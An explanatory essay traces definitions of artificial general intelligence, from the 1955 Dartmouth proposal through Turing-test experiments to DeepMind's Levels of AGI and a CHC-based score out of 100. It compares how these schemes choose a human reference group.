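# Defining Artificial General Intelligence and Measuring AI Against Humans

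## What do "AI" and "AGI" mean, and where did the terms come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of research and engineering that tries to make machines, mostly computer programs, do things that people do by thinking. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more ambitious goal within that field: an AI system that can do a very wide range of cognitive tasks, usually at or above some human level. People have not agreed on which tasks or which level. Researchers contrast AGI with narrow AI, which performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Several companies say they aim to build AGI, and in September 2026 one of them, OpenAI, said that AGI might have arrived or be close. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser compared that claim with older definitions of the term. He found that AGI arrived several years ago by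 some of those definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. In it, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College. They also gave the field its founding conjecture, that researchers could in principle describe every feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped for machines that would use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

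John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" deliberately. As a young mathematician at Dartmouth, he had been editing a volume of papers on automata with Claude Shannon, and he was disappointed that so few of them dealt with making machines behave intelligently. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, he recalled in 2006 that the new term was meant "to nail the flag to the mast". The name had little effect on the summer workshop itself. The foundation gave half the money requested, and the participants came and went with their own research agendas.

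The proposal itself does not define intelligence. The wording that encyclopedias quote comes from a mailing list McCarthy drew up after the workshop, which some copies of the proposal include as an appendix. In it, he described the goal as machine behaviour that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". According to Darling's *artificial intelligence*, Marvin Minsky, another of the four, paraphrased this in 1968, describing AI as the science of getting machines to do what "would require intelligence if done by man".

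Both men defined machine intelligence by reference to people. Under their definitions, a machine is intelligent if a human would need intelligence to do what it did. This avoids having to say what intelligence is, but it also seems to make a pocket calculator intelligent. A person needs intelligence to multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head, so by Minsky's wording a calculator that does the same is intelligent too, which few people would accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* objects more generally that these standard formulations avoid the question of whether behavior that shows intelligence in people also shows it in machines.

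McCarthy knew that the comparison with people was a stopgap. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers from 2007, he asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on relating it to human intelligence, and answered "Not yet." He explained that researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others, so they could not say in general "what kinds of computational procedures we want to call intelligent". Half a century after the 1955 conjecture that intelligence could be described precisely, researchers still had no such description. McCarthy did have a working definition that did not refer to humans, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", but he declined to use it for yes-or-no verdicts. He called a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performed impressively with a few well-understood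 mechanisms.

### Thinking or acting, like humans or rationally

McCarthy's two definitions differ in kind, as we can see using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. The scheme sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking (what goes on inside the system) or acting (what it does), and by whether success means resembling a human or being rational, which roughly means doing the right thing given what the system knows.

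| | Like humans | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Newell and Simon's logic program, compared with students' working | McCarthy's logical AI |
| **Acting** | A machine that passes Turing's test | A grandmaster-level chess program |

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought their program, the logic theory machine, to Dartmouth in 1956, and by McCarthy's account they were the stars of the meeting. They compared its output with records of students working on logic problems. The students had to rearrange strings of symbols according to rules, but did not need to understand the logic. Because the aim was to match how people reach their answers, a humanlike mistake counted as much as a correct proof. In work he began publishing in the late 1950s, McCarthy instead wanted to write facts about the world in mathematical logic and have the machine reason from them soundly, whether or not people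 reason that way.

The definitions in the bottom row depend only on what a machine does, not on how it works inside. A machine passes Alan Turing's 1950 test if it can convince a judge in a typed conversation that it is a person. A chess program does not have to resemble a person. McCarthy observed that such programs reached grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player has, "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". They are therefore poor models of human thought, but within chess they are very good rational actors.

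The 1956 and 1968 wordings belong at the bottom left, and McCarthy's later one belongs at the bottom right, where Russell and Norvig placed their own approach. Most definitions of AGI also belong in the bottom row, with the earliest two on different sides.

### Two coinages of "AGI"

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud was chiefly worried about molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things from molecules up, including weapons and more assemblers, so that a country could multiply its arsenal in days. Near the end of the paper, he added that advanced AI could pose the same danger by automating both the factories and the forces. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire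 general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could take a person's place.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, reports that Shane Legg came up with the phrase in 2001, four years after Gubrud's paper and without knowing of it, for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. Legg co-wrote the DeepMind paper, so this is partly his own testimony. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. They described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding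 and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created.

Both definitions require breadth and learning, but they have little else in common. Gubrud compared systems with the human brain and with jobs that humans hold, while Goertzel and Pennachin mentioned neither. They required self-understanding, whereas Gubrud explicitly excused a system from any competence it did not need for its work. A machine that could run every mine, cockpit and headquarters in the world without understanding its own nature would therefore be AGI under Gubrud's definition, but not under Goertzel and Pennachin's as worded. Gubrud's definition would exclude a slow, independent machine that fell well short of a human brain, but theirs would include it if it had some insight into itself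 and kept learning to handle unfamiliar kinds of problems.

Burnell and colleagues quote Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", which broadens it to cover operations of every sort. *AGI*, a short overview of definitions by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes the full wording.

### Why a new word, and what it does not mean

"Artificial intelligence" originally named the broad goal, but by the late 1990s most AI research focused on particular tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of "AGI" to frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of building broadly capable machines and wanted a term that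 would draw them back to that goal. McCarthy had a similar complaint about chess research, which he compared to geneticists racing fruit flies instead of studying them.

Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, a lean period for the field, people who even talked about building real thinking machines got a reputation as nutcases. The term "AGI" gave the few who persisted a shared name for their work. But Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research outside that group in those years, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it split the field into people doing meaningful work and everybody else. She also pointed out that many of the supposedly narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence generally.

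AGI is often confused with "strong AI", a term the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980 for the thesis that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has mental states. Searle rejected this thesis, denying that running a program is enough for understanding. His objection would stand even if machines took over every job, because their work wouldn't settle whether they understand anything. One can therefore expect AGI and disbelieve strong AI, and Gubrud's remark about consciousness leaves room for this position. Some later writers, including Ray Kurzweil, have added to the confusion by using "strong AI" as another name for AGI.

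Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It differs from AGI in its level of performance, which is separate from generality, the range of tasks a system can handle. Musser illustrates the distinction with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The pioneers of AGI expected machines to surpass people (Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point"), but at a later stage. Many people now use one word for both stages. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article that imagines a future war, uses Searle's phrase in its title and both "superintelligence" and "AGI" for an intellect far beyond any human's.

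### Language models, benchmarks and operational definitions

Current claims about AGI centre on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers cut a huge body of text into short pieces called tokens and train the network to predict each token from those before it. At every position in the text, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next. For example, if the text is "she put the kettle on the", the network might give the real next word, "stove", a probability of 0.2. The training program scores the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.6, and shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the probability had been 0.9, the error would have been about 0.1. After many such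 corrections, the network predicts text well. To write, it picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

Predicting the next word is as narrow a task as playing chess, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, argues that it is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. People can ask a system trained to do it for an open-ended set of things, so researchers can test only a sample of them.

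A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. For example, a model that correctly answers 170 of a benchmark's 200 exam questions scores 85%. Some popular benchmarks are exams written for people, such as the SAT or the American bar exam. Mitchell warned in Scientific American that these exams cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that can learn and adapt, and that a machine with a good score may not be able to do what a person with the same score could. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues want tests kept private, so that no model has seen the questions beforehand. They also note that the same model can give very different results when it tries the same task twice.

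Benchmarks make it tempting to define a thing by its test. An operational definition says which observation or test decides whether a term applies. For example, if a fever is defined as a body temperature of 38°C or more, anybody with a thermometer can check for one and get the same answer. The best-known example for the mind comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence "is what is measured by intelligence tests". Under this definition, test results settle who is intelligent, but people can still argue about whether the tests are any good. That argument is hard to avoid for machines, because a test that is a good sign of other abilities in people can mean little in a machine. McCarthy's example was digit span, the ability to repeat back a string of numbers, which correlates well with other intellectual abilities in children but is trivial for even the most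 limited computer.

Neither of the original definitions of AGI is operational. Goertzel and Pennachin did not say how to measure "a reasonable degree" of self-understanding. Gubrud came closer, since a machine can be put in a job and observed, but he gave no list of jobs and no pass mark. The definition OpenAI adopted in 2018, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", has the same gap.

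### Seventy definitions of intelligence

"AGI" is hard to define because "intelligence" is hard to define. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and group statements, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Alfred Binet, whose 1905 test led to modern IQ tests, thought the fundamental faculty was judgement. Lewis Terman, who adapted that test for Americans, defined intelligence as the ability "to carry on abstract thinking". Herbert Woodrow proposed "the capacity to acquire capacity". Howard Gardner defined it as the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values, so what counts as intelligence could vary between cultures. By the 1980s, Minsky was defining it as "the ability to solve hard problems".

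Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions expressed the same idea in different words. They identified three recurring features: intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with its environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these to define intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

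Legg and Hutter's definition fits some entries on the list better than others. The AI researchers' definitions often mention goals and environments, and several closely resemble Legg and Hutter's own, but Terman's mentions neither. Legg and Hutter answer that abilities such as learning and understanding are implicit in their definition, since an agent needs them to succeed in a wide range of environments. This answer works for abilities that improve an agent's results. It works less well for the definition given by James Drever, a psychologist on the list, who held that intelligence requires a creature to be aware, "however dimly", of how its behaviour bears on an objective. Legg and Hutter doubted that any definition could be the one correct one in an objective sense, and preferred theirs because it was concise, precise and general. Unlike the wordings of 1956 and 1968, it does not refer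 to humans. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) then turned it into a mathematical formula. To apply the informal version, someone still has to decide which environments make up "a wide range" and how much each of them counts.

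## Why is machine intelligence measured against humans, and against which humans?

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without mentioning people, but most definitions of AGI do mention them. One reason is that humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. In *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, George (2017), who worked at the AI company Vicarious, called the brain AGI's "one existence proof". Because brains exist, we know that a physical object can be generally intelligent. George thought there was no such proof for an intelligence without limits, which would need infinite computing power or infinite data.

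Human scores also make a benchmark result easier to interpret. If a model scores 62% on a test of legal reasoning, most readers can't tell whether that is good unless they also know that, say, practising lawyers average 55% and first-year students 40%. The comparison only works if a score means the same thing for a model as for a person, and George gave an example where it did not. In 2015, DeepMind researchers reported that a neural network played the video game Breakout at a human level. George's group found that such a network played much worse after a change as small as altering the screen's brightness, which people hardly notice. He wanted researchers to reserve the phrase "human-level" for benchmarks that require learning from few examples and coping with situations and tasks unlike those in training.

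The third, practical reason is that much of AI's effect on society depends on whether it can take a person's place. This is why Gubrud based his definition on jobs that would otherwise need a human mind. An employer deciding whether to replace a clerk will compare the machine with the clerk rather than with a mathematical ideal of intelligence. This reason holds even if humans are a poor guide to what intelligence is.

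### Four objections

If "general intelligence" means whatever people have, then people are generally intelligent by definition, which leaves open how general their intelligence is. In *The Relativity of AGI*, a mathematical paper on whether AGI can be coherently defined, Majumdar (2026) argued that it is not very general. Human competence fits the surroundings and cultures people grow up in, and people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. Majumdar concluded that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison" and cannot serve as a definition.

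A defender of measuring AI against humans can accept most of this. The metre was once the length of a particular metal bar, and it was still useful because everybody used the same bar. But Majumdar also pointed out that humans are not a single standard. People differ in upbringing, schooling and access to tools, so "as good as a human" has no fixed meaning until we specify which humans and under what conditions. I think this is the more damaging half of the argument, and it is why reference groups matter.

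Another complaint is that a human scale gives no credit for abilities that people lack. A machine that can read a million documents in an afternoon, which no person can do, gets no credit for it under a definition that lists only what humans do, and it may fail that definition because it cannot follow the plot of a film. Keeping a separate record of superhuman abilities would solve part of the problem. It would still be a mistake to treat meeting the definition as the point where AI starts to matter, since a machine with uneven abilities could change whole industries while failing at a few ordinary tasks.

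Our ancestors' needs also shaped the level of human ability, and nothing obvious happens to a machine as it passes that level. Moravec's paradox illustrates this. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence-test problems but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. His explanation was that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent. Crossing a cluttered room feels easier than algebra because we have inherited much more machinery for it, which works without our noticing.

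What is hard for people is therefore a bad guide to what is hard for machines. Exams make this worse because examiners want to rank candidates and so leave out anything every candidate can do. Many definitions of AGI avoid Moravec's examples by covering only "cognitive" tasks. Melanie Mitchell pointed out this restriction in Science Friday's *What Is AGI?*, observing that ChatGPT is not going to fix anyone's plumbing. But cognitive and physical work are hard to separate, since a plumber finds a leak partly by reasoning and partly by feeling around behind a pipe.

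The last objection is that measuring machines against humans encourages people to confuse being human-like with being human-level. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call a system human-like if it thinks the way humans do, and human-level if it thinks as well as they do. Neither implies the other. The chess programs McCarthy described were human-level without being human-like, and a faithful simulation of a toddler's reasoning would be human-like but far below an adult's level.

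Subasioglu and Subasioglu care more about the human-like kind. They share Mitchell's worry that a score may reflect training data rather than the capacity to learn, and they add that a score gives engineers no guidance on what to build. These points matter little to the employer with the clerk, who needs only the work done, but they matter to anyone who sees a human-level exam result and infers that the machine will behave like a human elsewhere.

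### Turing's game and French's seagulls

The Turing test is the best-known attempt to use humans as the measure, and it has all of these difficulties. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator in another room. The interrogator sends typed questions to both and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The pass mark was therefore how often a man succeeds at the same deception. Most later versions leave out gender and have a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

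Turing saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play the game well. Success would then be evidence of thinking, while failure would not rule it out. An interrogator could expose a machine by its perfect arithmetic, so Turing suggested that the machine would make deliberate mistakes to seem human.

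French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, made the objection vivid with a parable. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers fail to define flight. They decide instead to certify a machine as flying if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and jets fail this test, and so do bats and hummingbirds. What the philosophers have is a test for flying like a Nordic seagull, and French thought that Turing had likewise devised a test for human intelligence in particular. (George used flight to warn of the opposite error: a researcher who ignores birds altogether may end up building a catapult.)

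French also described how an interrogator could win. The day before the game, she asks a sample of people to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as hiding places. She then puts the same fifty to a hundred questions to both contestants and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the sample's averages is the human. People dislike "Flugblogs" because it evokes half-conscious associations with words like "ugly" and "blob". French argued that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could have the same associations. He agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he did not expect any to pass. French (2000) repeated that the test was "too hard and too anthropocentric" for anything but a carbon copy of a human being to pass.

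### Machines that pass

Language models have since passed the Turing test without being generally intelligent. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments whose first results were released in 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games.

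A program's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person, so a rate of 50% means interrogators could not tell the two apart. Jones and Bergen gave some models only a basic prompt to convince the interrogator they were human, with some background such as recent news. They also gave others the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later experiment with 205 Prolific participants, each game lasted fifteen minutes.

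| Program | Persona | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |

ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, was the control. Without it, a win rate near 50% could mean that the interrogators weren't trying, since guessing at random would give the same result. Against ELIZA, they identified the human 77% of the time, so they could tell the difference when it was easy to spot. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person nearly three times in four.

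The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, although the network and its knowledge stayed the same. Without a persona, GPT-4o, which can write essays and computer code, did no better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that people wrote ELIZA's rules too. Their reply seems a sound defence of the claim that the models passed. It gives less support to the test as a measure of intelligence, because changing a model's manner affected the result more than sixty years of progress in AI did.

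*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites ten tests in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 nine times, and recommends longer conversations. Ten tests of an older model provide little evidence about how far the earlier findings generalise, and the fifteen-minute experiment partly addresses the concern about length.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with no time limit. They predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, partly because there is much less Finnish than English to train on, but it passed. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Judges who relied on language did worst, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. However, the sample was small, and there was no weak control like ELIZA. By my calculation, the results are also compatible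 with judges being right almost two-thirds of the time in a larger study.

Bergen commented in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". The newer model in the Finnish experiment apparently could figure this out. Segersven and Henttonen gave it the description of the game that human players received and had it write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

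### What a pass is evidence of

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, sonnets and sums. Only 12% of the five-minute games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators who justified a verdict by saying that a witness didn't know something tended to be right, because ignorance is now a sign of being human. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought it was too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen infer that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, which also explains how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are.

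A pass is therefore good evidence that a program can stand in for a stranger in a short typed conversation without being caught, which matters a great deal for fraud and trust online. It is poor evidence that the program can learn a new job or finish a project, since no interrogator tested for either. Whether a pass shows thinking is a separate dispute. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who infer intelligence from the pass, people who accept the pass but deny the intelligence, and people who deny that any model has passed.

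French's claim that the game tests specifically for humanness looks stronger than it did in 1990. His claim that only something that had lived a human life could pass looks wrong for ordinary interrogators, perhaps because people have written down so much of what they experience. In Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experiences were among the least effective. But nobody in those games polled people beforehand, as French suggested, and specialists may do better than ordinary judges. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

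### Which humans?

Jones and Bergen compared models with students and online volunteers. Definitions of AGI use at least six reference groups, and the gap between the lowest and the highest is large.

| Reference group | What a system has to match | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | The person in the middle of the adult population | Most skilled work is above this level |
| Well-educated adult | Someone with broad schooling but no special training in the task | Schooling varies between countries and generations |
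| Skilled worker | Someone who does the task for a living | Every occupation needs its own baseline |
| Top professional | Roughly the best 1% of those workers | Few such people are available for testing |
| Best human | The best person at each task, usually someone different each time | No single human would pass |
| All humans combined | What people achieve together, with their institutions and records | Nobody can give humanity a test |

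Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses two of these levels in his scale, which The Decoder describes in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which puts it near the top row of the table. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence comes after full AGI.

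Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI has two stages. The system must first pass a large set of typical human tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and if they find none, it counts as a minimal AGI. Legg argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people might still be able to do something the machine can't, but that if nobody can find it with some effort, "for all practical purposes, you have an AGI". This standard is much stricter than the word "minimal" suggests, because a determined team could find a weak point in almost any individual human.

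Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a bar near the "best human" row. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The system could not have memorised the answer, as long as its builders kept all later material out of its training data. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed this test. It is also a better test of originality than of generality, because it poses a single problem in a single science, and a system that solved it might still be very bad at other tasks, such as organising a conference.

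Other proposals fall in between. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI compares systems with skilled adults, and a 2025 psychometric score uses a well-educated adult as its standard. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" implies a comparison with skilled workers but doesn't specify how skilled.

A hypothetical system scored against all adults on five tasks shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. It is at the 96th percentile for writing reports, the 99.9th for mathematics, the 72nd for learning unfamiliar software and the 58th for keeping a month-long project on track. It beats everyone at recalling facts, scored here as 100. Its average is about 85. The example assumes that a typical well-educated adult is at the 75th percentile on each task, a skilled worker at the 90th and a top professional at the 99th.

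| Reference group | Mark | Tasks at or above it | Pass if every task counts? | Pass on the average? | Pass on most tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 50 | 5 of 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-educated adult | 75 | 3 of 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Skilled worker | 90 | 3 of 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Top professional | 99 | 2 of 5 | No | No | No |
| Best human | 100 | 1 of 5 | No | No | No |

(Percentiles rank individuals, so they can't settle the case of all humans combined.)

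The same scores make the machine AGI under six of the fifteen definitions in this table but not under the other nine. The definitions differ only in which humans they compare the machine with and how they combine its scores.

A machine that passed even the top row, the easiest, on every task would be doing something that most adults can't. If the five abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 32 would reach the median on all of them (one half multiplied by itself five times). Abilities tend to go together in real people, so the share would be higher than that, but still well under half.

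## Can human-level ability be scored across the whole range of cognition?

The hypothetical machine above had scores on five hand-picked tasks. To score a real system, someone has to decide which tasks cover cognition, which people take the same tests, and how to combine the results. Since 2023, researchers have made three detailed attempts at this, two of them at Google DeepMind.

### Levels of AGI

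Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out the first DeepMind scheme, known as Levels of AGI. They reviewed nine earlier ideas, including Turing's game and Gubrud's definition, and drew six principles from them:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do and not the process behind it, so an AGI needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thinking.
2. It should require both generality and performance. A model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong doesn't yet have the generality that matters.
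3. It should cover cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional.
4. Showing that a system can do the tasks should be enough. Laws or ethical worries may keep a capable system out of use, and that says little about its ability.
5. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are hard to grade automatically.
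6. The definition should mark stages along the way, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars, instead of a single finish line.

The result is a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Crowd work on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
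| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
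| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system has to match the median of people who are literate and fluent in English, not of everyone. Morris and colleagues did not always follow this rule. They rated the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but under the rule they should have compared it with people who can draw. They did say that their ratings of example systems were approximate.

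A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall. They thought Competent AGI best matched many earlier definitions, while OpenAI's definition was closer to Virtuoso. The scheme is useful for clarifying disagreements about whether AGI exists, because two people may agree entirely about what the machines can do but have different levels in mind.

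The weak point is the word "most". A system that reaches the skilled median on 70 of 100 tasks is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means nine in ten. Morris and colleagues declined to set a threshold, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven. They also didn't say which tasks to include, or whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They left building a benchmark to a wider group of researchers and wanted testers to keep adding tasks to it.

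The levels give a vocabulary, but an operational definition would still need the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several families of AGI definition, finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels is underspecified. It also notes that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or benchmarks, which leaves those decisions tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme, Google DeepMind, which also builds some of the systems the scheme would grade.

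### Autonomy and degrees of generality

OpenAI's definition requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from 0 to 5, which describes how people and a system divide the work. At level 1 the AI is a tool, like a grammar checker. At the higher levels it is a consultant that people call on, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while a human guides it, and finally an agent that works alone. Greater ability makes these levels possible, but people still choose which one to use. A hospital could use a Virtuoso AGI only as a consultant, and it would still be an AGI under this scheme.

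The DeepMind grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) called the grid a valuable starting point but argued that generality comes in degrees. Their five levels are a single speciality (1), a family of related tasks (2), several different domains (3), most human cognitive domains (4) and all human cognitive domains (5). The Go program AlphaGo scores 1, and a Waymo self-driving car scores 2 because driving involves several related tasks. The DeepMind grid would class both as narrow. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score 3.

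*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents this as a critique of the DeepMind scheme, which it says treats generality as all or nothing. That criticism fits the scheme's table better than its text, which treats generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level. Generality in that sense is a matter of degree, since a system that reaches the skilled median on 40 of 100 tasks is less general, at that level, than one that reaches it on 70. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale depends on whether an agent operates "successfully" in a domain but gives no standard of success, so anybody using it would also need something like the DeepMind percentiles.

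### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

In October 2025, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, proposed a definition that comes with a numerical score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult".

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has shaped almost all the major clinical intelligence tests of recent decades. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who can repeat long strings of digits also tend to be good at repeating sentences, but are not especially good at mentally rotating shapes, the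 first two tests probably draw on a shared ability that the third doesn't. CHC theory arranges these abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and weighted each at 10%, so a system that passes everything scores 100, their threshold for AGI. These were the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

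| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
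| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was learned recently | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability splits into narrower skills, each with its own points. Reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. One adaptation test is the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which people work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got no points for adaptation and half the points for induction. Most adults would find the memory storage questions easy, but neither model scored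 any points on them. These questions involve tasks such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or the topic of yesterday's conversation.

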